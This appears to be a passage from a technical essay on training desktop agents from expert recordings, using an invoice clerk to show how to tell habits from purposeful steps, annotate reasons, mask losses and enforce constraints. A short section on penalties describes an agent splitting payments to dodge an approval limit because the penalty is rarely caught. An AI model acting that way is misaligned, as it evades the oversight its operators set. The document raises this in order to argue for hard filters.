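An expert's stable patterns can come from idiosyncrasy or from special knowledge. One clerk may be harsher on foreign suppliers out of prejudice, while another may be harsher on building firms because she used to work for one and knows how they pad their bills. Their answers would look equally consistent. The developer can check both patterns against the outcomes and ask each clerk what she sees in those invoices.

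Averaging the five clerks' estimates would reduce the spread from 14 points to about 6 if their errors are unrelated, but it wouldn't reduce an error they share. If all five overestimate the problem with round totals by 20 points, the average will too, and none of that error will appear in the division above, because the clerks don't disagree about it.

### Two good ways of doing the same thing

Experts can also disagree because the task allows more than one good method. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (2023) drew on 64 interviews with anesthesiologists who had each handled one of four simulated emergencies. Anesthesiologists given the same case differed in how they interpreted and managed it. A developer who treated every such difference as a personal habit would discard some of their expertise.

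Suppose all five clerks always confirm new bank details on an invoice, but three do it by telephoning the supplier, and the other two write to the address on file and hold the payment until they get an answer. Under a 70% threshold, neither action would count as mandatory, because only 60% of the clerks telephone and 40% write. The clerks might rate both actions as optional, and an agent could then follow the protocol exactly without ever confirming a new account.

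The developer should therefore use the map of the work to count how many experts perform each function, as well as each action. Telephoning and writing are alternatives, because both confirm the payee. One clerk types initials where the other four type nothing and do nothing else instead. The initials look like a personal habit, unless that clerk is doing something on the others' behalf.

Besides serving the same function, the two methods should lead to similar results on similar invoices, including forged ones, because one method may do the job badly. It also helps to ask each clerk what she would do if she couldn't use her usual method. If the clerk who telephones says she would write to the address on file, but not when the payment is due tomorrow, she understands what the call is for and when a letter wouldn't be adequate. A clerk who usually types her initials would probably just save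 the file if she couldn't type them.

Real alternatives often come with other steps that make them safe. The clerks who write to suppliers hold the payment while they wait for a reply, but those who telephone get an answer at once and don't need to hold it. An agent trained on recordings of all five clerks might learn to write to the supplier like the first group but release the payment immediately like the second. Each action would match what an expert had done, but the money could reach a thief before the supplier opened the letter.

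## Testing a step by changing the situation

If the bank dropped its 3 p.m. deadline, a clerk who waits because of the deadline should stop waiting, while one who waits out of habit should keep waiting. A developer can make a change like this in a practice copy of the accounting system and watch what the clerk does. Asking her in an interview what she would do gets only her guess.

### How psychologists test for habits

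The test comes from experiments on rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then made some of the rats averse to the food they had pressed for, and a control group averse to the other food. Afterwards both groups could press the lever again, but no food came. The rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than the control group.

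The control group was necessary because acquiring an aversion to a food might discourage a rat from pressing levers at all. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in lever pressing had to come from which food the lever used to produce. The researchers also had to withhold the food during the test, because rats that received food they now disliked could have learned on the spot to stop pressing. Without food, the rats had to rely on what they already knew about the lever and what they now wanted. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

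A habit gives the opposite result. After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse if offered it, according to a review by Bouton (2021), *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed the lever as much as other rats when it delivered no pellets, but pressed less once it did. Someone testing the clerk should therefore withhold the results of her choices until the test is over, or she may drop a habit before the tester has seen it.

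Practice alone doesn't always produce a habit. Dickinson argued that habits form when an animal no longer experiences the result changing as its behaviour changes. In Bouton's laboratory, rats were still pressing for a purpose after about 1,000 rewards if food came during only half of the tones that signalled it. When food came during every tone, they formed a habit. A clerk who has waited until three every day for three years hasn't recently seen what happens when she doesn't, so her rule could have become a habit even if it began with a good reason.

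A second test, contingency degradation, breaks the link between the action and its result. The food is still attractive, but it comes just as often without pressing, so a rat that presses to get food should press less. Researchers sometimes use both tests, as in the mouse study *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors*. Both could also be used with the clerk, who says she waits so that she can recall a mistaken payment. The developer could apply the first test by telling her that the bank now refunds every mistaken payment, which would make recalls worthless. The developer could apply the second by having the bank in the practice system hold all payments overnight, so that she could recall them whether or not she had waited.

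### Why people are harder to test

By 2018, only one experiment had shown people acting more out of habit after extra practice. Participants pressed keys to earn snacks for either one day or three days, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. The group that had practiced for three days kept pressing keys to earn that snack.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to show such an effect. In one, people pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected one wrist from the shocks. People who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal than people who had practised twice. In another, one group pressed keys for snacks about 2,100 times and another about 11,400 times, but both cut back equally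 on pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

People still pressed for unwanted snacks to some extent. But as de Wit and colleagues point out, this test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak control over one's actions. A clerk who keeps waiting after the deadline has gone may have a firm routine, or she may be tired and not thinking about the change.

Two later replications also found no effect of extra practice, but most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after a single day of practice. The researchers concluded the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected many of these participants still had a reason to press. They might have wanted the food for later, thought a high score was the point of the experiment, or been bored.

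Their own version used pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After training, a message told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the others changed it somewhat. A higher proportion clearly changed after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the reverse of what habit theory predicts. People who still rated the costly item as relatively pleasant tended to change least, and data from the two replications showed a similar pattern. The correlations were modest (0.20 to 0.32), so leftover goals are probably only part of the explanation. Still, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues sensibly recommend checking, for each person, whether the change in value has worked.

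Habits show up more readily when people have to hurry. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four signals to four keys 4,000 times and another about 40 times. The researchers then swapped two of the keys. The group with more practice pressed the old key more often when they had to respond fast, but the groups didn't differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds to respond. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, let people correct their answers instead of forcing them to hurry. The effect of extra practice appeared in the first second and a half and had largely gone by the third second.

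The clerk has hours to decide when to release a payment. If these results apply to her, she could notice that the deadline is gone and override a real habit, which would make the habit look like a purpose.

The result can also depend on the choice of test. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave people six days of practice. Then, under time pressure, they asked some to hold back a response that had lost its value and others to switch to a different response. The two tests gave different results. An earlier study they cite measured each person's habits in two ways and found no correlation between the scores.

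Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, tested a habit that people already had, which makes their experiment the closest to a long-standing office routine. They asked students to press a key at a green light and hold back at a red one, or the reverse. The students were less accurate with the reversed rule, while other students did equally well with either rule for blue and purple lights. Feedback alone didn't remove the difference, but feedback combined with a cash incentive did. The clerk might likewise suppress a habit during a test if she thought her job depended on the result.

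### Removing the reason and leaving the cue

The developer can test what prompts the clerk's telephone calls by giving her an otherwise identical invoice with the usual account number. If she doesn't call, the new number was probably the cue. This doesn't show whether she calls for a purpose or out of habit, because habits also depend on cues. To find that out, the developer has to keep the new number but remove the reason for calling.

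| Step | What stays the same | What changes | If she acts for the reason | If she acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephoning the supplier | The invoice has a new account number | A note in the file says a colleague confirmed the number with the supplier that morning | She doesn't call | She calls |
| Filling in the spreadsheet | She has a new total to record | The accounting system now blocks duplicates | She stops | She carries on |
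| Typing her initials | The "Save" window opens | The system adds the approver's name to the file | She leaves them out | She types them |
| Waiting until three | She approves an invoice at eleven | The bank's deadline moves to five | She waits until five | She releases the payment at three |

Moving the deadline is often better than removing it, because the clerk then has to do something different rather than just not wait. Rafei and colleagues describe a study in which habits were much easier to detect when people had to switch responses than when they had to hold one back.

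The clerk may also keep a step as a quick precaution. A second call takes three minutes and a forged invoice could cost thousands, so she might call even though she believes her colleague. Ceceli and colleagues give the example of looking both ways before crossing an empty street, which is a habit worth keeping. The developer can make the step take longer, for instance by having the supplier's phone line quote a 40-minute wait. If she calls when the line is free but not when it is busy, she is probably weighing the wait against the risk of a forged invoice.

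The clerk may not have noticed the change or believed it. De Wit and colleagues asked their participants afterwards how sure they had been that the disconnected wrist was safe. The developer can ask the clerk what she thought the deadline was, and disregard any trial in which she thought it was still three.

A very obvious change causes the opposite problem, because the clerk may realize what the developer is testing. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reports that responses triggered by a cue tend to survive when a reward loses some of its value but not when it loses all of it. So a clerk who waits on purpose may keep waiting after a small change, while one who waits out of habit may stop after a large one. A reasonable compromise is to announce the new deadline as a real bank would, in a message that also mentions a few unrelated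 changes.

The practice system can also interrupt a habit. Bouton describes rats that pressed from habit in one box but for a purpose in another. Unexpected food shortly before the test also interrupted the habit. He suggests that de Wit and colleagues might have got their results because people formed habits that some feature of the experiment then switched off. The clerk should therefore use the practice system at her own desk, and spend a few days getting used to it before the test.

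### Stopping the recording before the next step

A developer can also play a recording, black out the screen just before something important and ask the expert what comes next. Psychologists call this temporal occlusion and have used it mainly to study how well people anticipate events. Skilled tennis players, for example, predict the direction of a serve from limited visual information better than novices do.

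McGuigan, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts*, describe how to make such recordings for police work. Four experienced police teachers helped write ten scenarios, and nine rated them for realism and for how well they might separate skilled officers from less skilled ones. The team filmed six and kept four after a trial with eight students and two teachers. At each pause, viewers list possible actions and how likely they would be to take each one, name the important cues, and describe what is going on. At the last pause, they also predict what will happen in the next few seconds. The team has not yet tested whether the scenarios distinguish experts from novices.

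The developer could show the clerk a recording, stop it as a new account number appears, and ask what she would do next. The recording should be of another clerk's work, because she might remember her own. A second version could include the note from her colleague. This test puts no money at risk.

She is only saying what she would do, so she may describe the official procedure instead of what she actually does. She may also leave out the initials, because she types them without thinking. If the recording stops only at suspicious moments, she will know from the pause that something looks wrong, so the developer should also include some pauses where nothing is wrong. The method is also slow. In the police trial, two or three scenarios took about an hour, partly because the participants wrote their answers.

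### Leaving the step out

If nobody can say whether a step matters, the firm can try working without it. It might ask the clerk to leave out her initials for a month and see whether anyone complains. Unlike the other tests, this one checks whether the result depends on the step, whatever her reason for it. It is suitable only where the firm can easily fix a mistake.

A month without problems can be misleading if the step guards against something rare. Suppose one invoice in 500 is a duplicate that only the spreadsheet would catch. A month with 200 invoices has a 67% chance of including no such duplicates, so dropping the spreadsheet would probably look harmless. Even if the firm knows that no duplicates got through that month, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 1.5%, or three a month. It's better to put some duplicates into the practice system or have a colleague keep the spreadsheet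 without telling the clerk what it shows.

The clerk may also compensate for losing her spreadsheet by checking every total more carefully, and the firm would then underestimate how useful the spreadsheet is. Nobody should leave out the telephone call when real money is at stake.

### The 3 p.m. rule in numbers

Suppose that on five days, spread over several weeks, the practice system includes a bank with no 3 p.m. deadline. The bank holds every payment until the next morning no matter when the clerk releases it, so she gains nothing by waiting. The developer assumes that the clerk would drop a purposeful rule in 90% of such cases and a habit in 20%. On four of the five days, she releases the payment at once.

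If each day is independent and the rule lapses with probability *r*, the probability of exactly four lapses in five is

5 × *r*⁴ × (1 − *r*)

This gives 0.328 for a purposeful rule and 0.0064 for a habit, so the result favours purpose by about 51 to 1. If the developer thought the two equally likely beforehand, the probability of purpose is now 98%. If they thought habit four times as likely, it is 93%.

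The answer depends heavily on these rates, which nobody has measured for professionals. The table also includes the case where she releases the payment immediately on only one day.

| Purposeful rule lapses | Habit lapses | Lapses on 4 of 5 days | Lapses on 1 of 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 51 to 1 for purpose | 910 to 1 for habit |
| 90% | 50% | 2 to 1 for purpose | 350 to 1 for habit |
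| 60% | 20% | 40 to 1 for purpose | 5 to 1 for habit |
| 30% | 20% | 4 to 1 for purpose | 1.1 to 1 for habit |

If the clerk mostly stops waiting, the developer needs to know how often a habit would lapse. The laboratory results suggest that the rate could be well above 20%, because she has plenty of time to think and the practice system is unfamiliar. If the rate is 50%, her stopping is almost no evidence of purpose. If she mostly keeps waiting, the developer needs to know how often a purposeful rule would lapse. She might wait just to be safe when waiting has no downside, and if that rate is 30%, the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

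The developer can improve the estimates by also testing steps whose explanation is already fairly clear. If the clerk has said that a former manager wanted the initials and nobody else needs them, they are probably a habit. The developer can then count how often she leaves them out when the system adds her name, which gives a rough idea of how often her habits lapse in this setting.

The five days may not be independent either. If she guesses what the test is for on the first day and acts on that guess from then on, the five days provide about as much evidence as one, and a single lapse favours purpose by only 4.5 to 1. Mixing the test cases with ordinary invoices and other changes makes her less likely to guess.

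A result of 51 to 1 would make the reason she gave in her interview much more believable. But even if she kept waiting, the wait could still be useful to the firm.

### Choosing which steps to test

A step is worth testing if it is unclear whether the step matters and a wrong label would be expensive. Let *p* be the probability that the step matters. If the developer drops it, the expected loss is *p* times the cost of losing a step that matters. If they keep it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the cost of keeping a useless one. Without a test, they would choose the option with the smaller expected loss, so a perfect test could save at most that amount. Here are some invented figures for the clerk's first year of invoices.

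| Step | Chance that it matters | Cost of dropping it if it matters | Cost of keeping it if it doesn't | Most a test could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank check | 99% | $50,000 | $500 | $5 |
| Initials | 1% | $1,000 | $500 | $10 |
| Spreadsheet | 40% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Waiting until three | 50% | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |

A mistake about the bank check would cost the most, but there is too little doubt about that step to make a test worthwhile. The spreadsheet and the wait are better steps to test, though a real test would save less than the table suggests because its result could be wrong.

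The developer should try easier sources first, such as the software supplier and the bank. A test is more useful for questions that no outsider can answer, such as whether the clerk would make an exception for a supplier about to stop deliveries. Split payments don't need a test, because there is no doubt about them.

Preparing the practice cases may cost more than the clerk's time, but the developer can use them again later to test the trained agent.

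## Writing reasons into the training data

By this stage the developer may know why the clerk waits until three and that nobody needs her initials, but an agent can't learn either from the recordings, which still contain only clicks and screens. The developer therefore attaches a rationale, or written reason, to each recorded step. The clerk can supply the rationales, alone or with help, or a language model can guess them. Guessing is cheapest, and some of the largest open collections of desktop recordings rely on it.

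### Letting a model guess

For *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. The demonstrators were students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies. By GPT-4o's estimate, 12.9% of the tasks needed professional knowledge.

Software first shortens each recording by merging the thousands of mouse and keyboard signals in a typical task into a few actions, such as a click or a typed sentence. It pairs each click with the screen as it looked before the mouse began to move, because a later screenshot would show the pointer already on the correct button.

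Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compares the screens before and after each action. If a step looks wrong or redundant, the model explains why, and training skips that step. It writes a reason for each remaining step, using the task, the earlier actions, the comments from the check, the screens and the action itself, with a red mark where the person clicked. Finally, it rewrites vague task descriptions to be more precise and scores each recording for efficiency and difficulty.

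Each step has a description of the screen, a thought and a short statement of the action. The thought may include a plan for later steps or a note about an earlier mistake. Adding the reasons costs about $0.60 per task, compared with roughly $0.90 for recording it.

A checker that drops redundant steps could help the clerk's developer, but it has to judge redundancy from the screen and the task description. It might drop her comparison of bank details, which changes nothing on the invoice, and keep her initials, which visibly change the file name. Her telephone call involves no click or keystroke, so there would be no action to attach a reason to. Rewriting the task description could also make her habit part of the assignment, for example by changing "approve the invoice" to "approve the invoice and save it with initials in the file name".

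### What the added reasoning did

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on screens and actions alone, it completed 4.4% of the 369 computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Their full method reached 18.5%, but it added other changes along with the reasons, such as general text in the training data and more screenshots of recent steps. The reasons may therefore not explain the whole increase, and narrower comparisons give a better idea of their effect.

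| Starting point | Change | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Training with short reasons | Longer reasons that also look for mistakes | 11.5% to 15.3% |
| Training only on thoughts followed by actions | Adding versions without the thought, and versions with a screen description | 13.1% to 18.5% |
| Trained agent states its next action | The same agent writes a thought first | 16.9% to 18.5% |

The first row is the best test of whether the content of the reasons matters. Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer reasons helped because the agent became better at correcting its own errors, which has little to do with knowing why a person took a step. The second row shows a larger gain from presenting much the same material in several forms. The difference in the third row could be chance, since three identical runs of another of their models ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. No row compares training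 with and without reasons while holding everything else fixed.

In 2025, the best OpenCUA model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Master* that a model less than half the size scored 80.2 on the same benchmark and 36.9 on OSWorld 2.0. They built their training data from instructional videos and new tasks composed from them, with automatic checks of whether the agent had succeeded. Open agents have therefore improved a great deal without relying on interviews with experts.

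### A useful reason can still be the wrong one

*CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies OpenCUA's method to more specialized work. Human experts designed and recorded about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications, including the accounting program GnuCash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then added a commentary averaging 497 words per step, of which about 194 are reasoning and the rest describe the screen, the action and its outcome. The main results come from testing existing OpenCUA models on the recordings, so they don't show what the new reasons would add to training.

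At that length, there would be too much commentary for the clerk to check all of it. If each invoice took 20 recorded steps, 200 invoices would come with about two million words, which would take more than 130 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

A model's guess at an expert's reason can improve an agent even when the guess is wrong. "The bank details match, so next I'll compare the total" helps an agent keep its place, even if the clerk never had that thought. Writing down which button it is looking for may help the agent find the button, and describing an error message may help it recover.

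The difference matters when the situation changes. A model might explain the clerk's wait by writing, "It's mid-afternoon, so I'll release today's approved payments together." This reason fits every recording, but if the bank moved its deadline to five, an agent that had learned it would still release payments at three, and they would leave the same day with little time for a recall. For a split payment, the model might write that the form doesn't accept such a large amount. A reviewer who read that would think the split was technically necessary and miss that it avoided the second approver.

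The model that writes the reasons in OpenCUA sees each action before explaining it, so like Nisbett and Wilson's onlooker, it can find a plausible reason for almost anything. A stronger model would make better guesses, and might well recognize the bank check as a guard against fraud. It still couldn't infer this bank's terms, or that a former manager once asked for initials, unless someone supplied that information.

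Presenters in tutorial videos often explain what they are doing. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. GPT-5 wrote a short reason for each step, using the action, the screens before and after it, and anything the presenter said within a minute of it. A presenter might say they are saving a copy because the next command can't be undone, a reason no screenshot would show.

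Training an agent on this material and then on human demonstrations raised its score on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%. The videos supplied new actions as well as new reasons, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the narration. The stored steps also have no field showing whether each reason came from the presenter or from GPT-5.

A more direct experiment would train two agents on the same recordings, one with the experts' real reasons and one with a model's guesses at those reasons. It would then need to test them in situations that differ from the recordings, such as a bank with a different deadline, because the two agents might do equally well on ordinary invoices.

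### Drawing reasons out in conversation

The clerk could write the reasons herself, but people who write alone tend to skip what seems obvious and tidy up the rest. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) propose recording a conversation between the expert and a carefully chosen partner, then editing the transcript into training examples.

The partner needs to know enough to follow the expert but not so much that they share the expert's unstated assumptions. A complete outsider asks questions that are too broad, and the expert ends up giving a beginner's lesson. In fields such as finance, Zou and Xu think the partner should know the basic rules and jargon to tell a recited policy from a real judgment. The partner doesn't follow a script. In the strongest questions, the partner changes an assumption the expert hasn't mentioned and asks what would follow. The clerk's partner might ask whether she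 would still telephone if the supplier had told her in person last week that it was changing banks.

The partner also decides when to stop asking for reasons, because an expert would stop too early on the judgments that feel most obvious. If the partner presses for too long, the expert invents justifications just to have an answer, which is a particular danger when a habit has no reason behind it.

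The two authors tested the method by acting as the pair themselves, with Xu as the expert. They discussed decisions about plot and character in detective and mystery fiction and produced 20 samples of reasoning. Xu also wrote 20 samples alone on the same topics. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 40 from 1 to 5 without being told where each came from.

| Measure | Conversation | Writing alone |
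|---|---|---|
| Naturalness: keeps hesitation, trial and error, self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Reasoning tested against changed assumptions | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Every conversation sample scored higher on naturalness than every written one. But hesitation and self-correction raise the score, and the transcript editors deliberately kept these, while writers usually delete them. Xu also spoke with a partner but wrote alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking from the effect of having a partner. Zou and Xu argue that a person talking alone into a recorder would keep more false starts than a writer. A third set of samples, with Xu speaking alone, would show how much the partner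 contributed.

The row on unstated assumptions matters most to the clerk's developer, and the partner made no difference there. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have given credit for technical terms that only hint at an assumption, or that Xu already explains himself unusually well. They also note that neither of them had trained in asking the harder kinds of question. Any of these could explain the result, but the method's main promised benefit has no support so far.

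Zou and Xu didn't train a model on either set in this experiment, leaving that to a companion paper. So the experiment provides no evidence that an agent learns more from hesitant, natural reasoning than from the denser written kind.

The method is at least quick, since about three hours of conversation produced all 20 samples. But the editing removes most of the partner's follow-up questions, which help show whether the expert volunteered a reason or gave it only when pressed. A developer who borrows the method should keep those questions in a separate file, even if the agent never sees them.

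### Combining work records with interviews

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a commercial platform that draws on documents and interviews. For 20 practitioners, including accountants, auditors and a mediator of workplace injury disputes, the platform turned 1,576 files into 13,113 reusable entries such as rules, exceptions and procedures. The mediator supplied only two interview files, which produced 167 entries.

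The platform describes each case by its context, cues, judgment, action, limits and outcome. It then looks for nine kinds of information, called layers, including what the person paid attention to, how they chose an action, what they expected to happen, their habits and their constraints.

The habit layer counts how often a sequence of steps recurs. If *s* is the sequence and *Sᵢ* the list of steps in case *i*, its support across *N* cases is

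supp(*s*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*s* ≤ *Sᵢ*]

The bracket equals 1 if the steps of *s* occur in that case in the right order, even with other steps in between, and 0 otherwise. Repeats within a case count once. The clerk's initials appear on all 200 invoices, so their support is 1. Assuming someone has added the telephone calls to the log, a bank check followed by a call occurs in three cases, so its support is 0.015.

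The platform counts within comparable cases. Among the three invoices with changed bank details, the support for the call is also 1. Three cases are very few, so *KUPAS MASTER* requires checking the sample size, the exceptions and whether the pattern lasts over time. Even so, grouping the cases reveals a rare precaution that a simple count would obscure.

Under the platform's rules, a repeated action is evidence of a habit, but not of competence or a requirement, even when its support is high. Requirements belong in the constraint layer and need a basis such as a law or a written procedure. The approval limit would go there, while the initials would stay among the habits. This distinction is right, but the platform uses "habit" for anything a person does regularly, so the bank check would also count as a habit.

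Habits can still reach the agent because the platform's step-by-step procedures are partly based on them. A reviewer has to notice when a procedure includes a step that only one person likes. In the sample, automated review had covered 818 candidate entries for eight practitioners, but people had finished verifying only nine of those entries.

The platform also has a useful check for whether rewriting a rule has changed when it applies. A rule applies when its conditions hold and none of its exceptions do, and the rewritten rule should apply in exactly the same situations. If "release payments after three, unless the supplier is about to stop deliveries" became "release payments after three", the new rule would cover a case that the clerk had excluded.

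To evaluate the platform, the team put 177 professional questions to three versions of an agent. One question was whether an accident on a detour to collect a child after work could count as a workplace injury. A language model graded the answers on seven criteria, for a total score out of 100.

| Version | What it could use | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The question alone | 70.63 |
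| Document search | The practitioner's original files | 79.75 |
| Full platform | Entries and procedures made from those files | 89.58 |

The second and third versions drew on the same source files, so organizing the material seems to help. The full platform scored higher on 176 of the 177 questions, but took 57 seconds per answer instead of 34.

The team didn't test a version without the habit layer, and the last increase of about ten points reflects all nine layers, the review process and the procedures together. The questions called for professional advice. The grader had no criterion for whether the platform had correctly separated a practitioner's habits from the needs of the job, so a procedure with several harmless quirks could still have earned a high score.

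The team had the agent look up entries when it needs them instead of training a model on them, so a firm that finds a mistaken reason can correct the entry without retraining anything.

### A record for each step

The developer can combine the strengths of these methods by keeping a short record for each kind of step, separate from any text a model writes about that step. Here are records for two of the clerk's steps, based on her interview answers and assuming the bank has confirmed its terms.

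| Field | Waiting until three | Typing initials |
|---|---|---|
| Action | She holds an approved payment and releases it after 3 p.m. | She adds her initials to the file name |
| Cue | An approved invoice, to be paid through the bank with the 3 p.m. deadline | The "Save" window opens |
| Goal | Leave time to recall a mistaken payment | None found; a former manager once asked for initials |
| Constraint | The supplier must get the money on time; she wouldn't wait if it were about to stop deliveries | An approval must show who really made it |
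| Accepted alternatives | For an urgent invoice, have a colleague check it and pay in the morning | Leave them out |
| Source of the reason | The clerk, when asked; the bank's terms; a test in the practice system | The clerk, when asked; the accounting system, which stores her login |
| Confidence | High that the bank holds late payments overnight; moderate that this is why she waits | High that nobody needs them; moderate about how they began |
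| Decision | The firm chooses between time for recalls and faster payment | Don't copy |

The **goal** field can stay empty if nobody has found a purpose, since a plausible guess would hide that from the next reader. A model can still suggest reasons, but they should be recorded as suggestions and put to the clerk as questions. *KUPAS MASTER* follows a similar rule, storing a model's proposed reasons apart from what people observed or said.

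**Accepted alternatives** keep the agent from treating one clerk's method as the only correct one. Wang and colleagues did something similar for a separate test set of 100 tasks, manually adding several valid actions at each step. For the clerk's work, an alternative may need more than one action, such as writing to the supplier and holding the payment until the reply arrives.

The **source** field should show whether a reason was volunteered by the clerk, given by her when pressed, found in a document, established by a test, or guessed by a model. "Expert interview" is too vague a label because it would cover both "I always do it" and her memory of an overpayment, which deserve different amounts of trust.

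**Confidence** needs a separate entry for each claim in a reason, such as the bank's overnight hold and the clerk's motive for waiting.

*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system for preserving the knowledge of retiring energy workers. The system would assign more confidence to an item when several documents support it, then ask the expert to approve it. Cervera reports no results yet. Both steps are sensible but easy to overrate, because three summaries of the same interview are still one source, and the clerk might approve a reason that merely sounds like her, much as people explained why they had chosen a photograph they hadn't chosen.

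Six records would cover the clerk's recurring steps, with a few more for exceptions. She could read them all in a few minutes, but she could not read two million words of commentary. A model could then write a short thought for each recorded instance, as in OpenCUA, but take any reason from these records. Where a record's goal is blank, the model would describe only the action and the screen. The developer would have to add the telephone calls by hand, including which number the clerk dialled.

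This arrangement might keep the practical benefits of written reasoning without presenting guesses as the clerk's intent. It is still only a proposal, and a model may add a purpose that isn't in the record. Someone should compare a sample of the thoughts with the records, starting with the steps where a wrong reason would do the most harm.

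## Training the agent and checking what it copied

Each kind of step now has a recorded decision on whether the agent should copy it. Ordinary behavioural cloning ignores these decisions, so the developer has to build them into the training. The developer then has to test the trained agent, because it may have picked up a habit anyway.

### Leaving a habit out of the loss

Behavioural cloning amounts to reducing a number called the loss, which is −log π(*a* | *h*) for each recorded action *a*. Here *h* is the context, meaning everything on record up to that point in the task. To leave some steps out, the developer gives each step *t* a mark *m*, which is 1 for a step to learn and 0 for a step to ignore:

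*L* = −Σ *mₜ* log π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*)

If the clerk's initials have a mark of 0, they stay in the context of later steps, but the agent gets no credit for predicting them.

Developers already use such marks to stop agents from learning mistakes. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained programming agents on about 18,000 recordings of a stronger model at work. Their software searched the recordings for error messages, and the agents were not trained to copy the steps that had caused them, except where the stronger model was running tests or reproducing a bug. Without this masking, a small model solved 40.2% of the test problems instead of 42.2%, and a larger one solved 50.4% instead of 52.6%. The gain is modest, and errors are easier to find than habits. Typing initials never produces an error message, so the marks for the clerk's steps have to come from the developer's records.

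A mark of 0 doesn't discourage a step, so a model that already tends to put initials in file names may keep doing so. It also leaves the agent with no example of what to do when the "Save" window opens. The developer can add the action the clerk would otherwise have taken, clicking "Save". Split payments need more work because ignoring both halves leaves the agent with no example of how to pay a large invoice. Someone has to record one being sent to the second approver.

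### Accepting more than one right action

Suppose the clerk opens the payment form from a menu, and a keyboard shortcut does the same thing. The developer can list both in a set *A*(*h*) of acceptable actions and train on their total probability:

*L* = −log Σ π(*a* | *h*), summed over the actions *a* in *A*(*h*)

Suppose the policy gives the menu and the shortcut a probability of 0.45 each. If only the menu counts as correct, the loss is −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80, and training would lower the shortcut's probability even though the shortcut is also acceptable. If both count, the loss is −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11. This loss comes from the 0.10 that the policy gives to other actions, which should shrink.

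The set of acceptable next steps has to depend on what the agent has already done. For instance, once it has written to a supplier about a new account, the only acceptable next step is to hold the payment until the supplier replies.

### Turning constraints into filters and penalties

A filter removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If *c*(*a*, *h*) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the agent acts on

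π′(*a* | *h*) = *c*(*a*, *h*) π(*a* | *h*) / Σ *c*(*b*, *h*) π(*b* | *h*)

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*. A filter for the approval limit has to add up all the payments for an invoice, because each half of a split payment is under the limit.

The alternative to a filter is a penalty. The agent is trained to maximize E[*R*] − λE[*C*], where *R* is its reward, *C* counts violations and λ is the penalty for each one. The agent may still break a rule if doing so gains more than the expected penalty. Suppose splitting a payment avoids a delay that would lose the agent 10 points, the penalty is 100 points, and the firm's check catches one split in 20. The expected penalty is only 5 points, so the agent gains by splitting. A filter is better for the approval limit, while a penalty suits a goal that other goals sometimes override, such as paying suppliers quickly.

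Choosing λ by hand is difficult, and Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, let the training adjust it. They wanted robots to move in the style of a demonstration without doing the task worse:

maximize *v*ˢ(π) subject to *v*ᵍ(π) ≥ α*v*ᵍ\*

Here *v*ˢ measures how well the robot imitates the style, *v*ᵍ how well it does the task, and *v*ᵍ\* the best task performance so far. The developer chooses α, the fraction of that best performance the robot must keep. When performance falls below that fraction, λ rises and the task counts for more. A simulated humanoid robot learned from movements recorded on flat ground and then had to handle stairs and stepping stones. It copied the style well but failed on both when imitation was fixed at half of the total reward. With the adjustable weight, it handled both and kept much of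 the style.

This method removes a habit only if the habit lowers the task score. The clerk's initials don't lower the score under most scoring schemes, so an agent trained this way would probably keep them.

### Relying on the wrong cue

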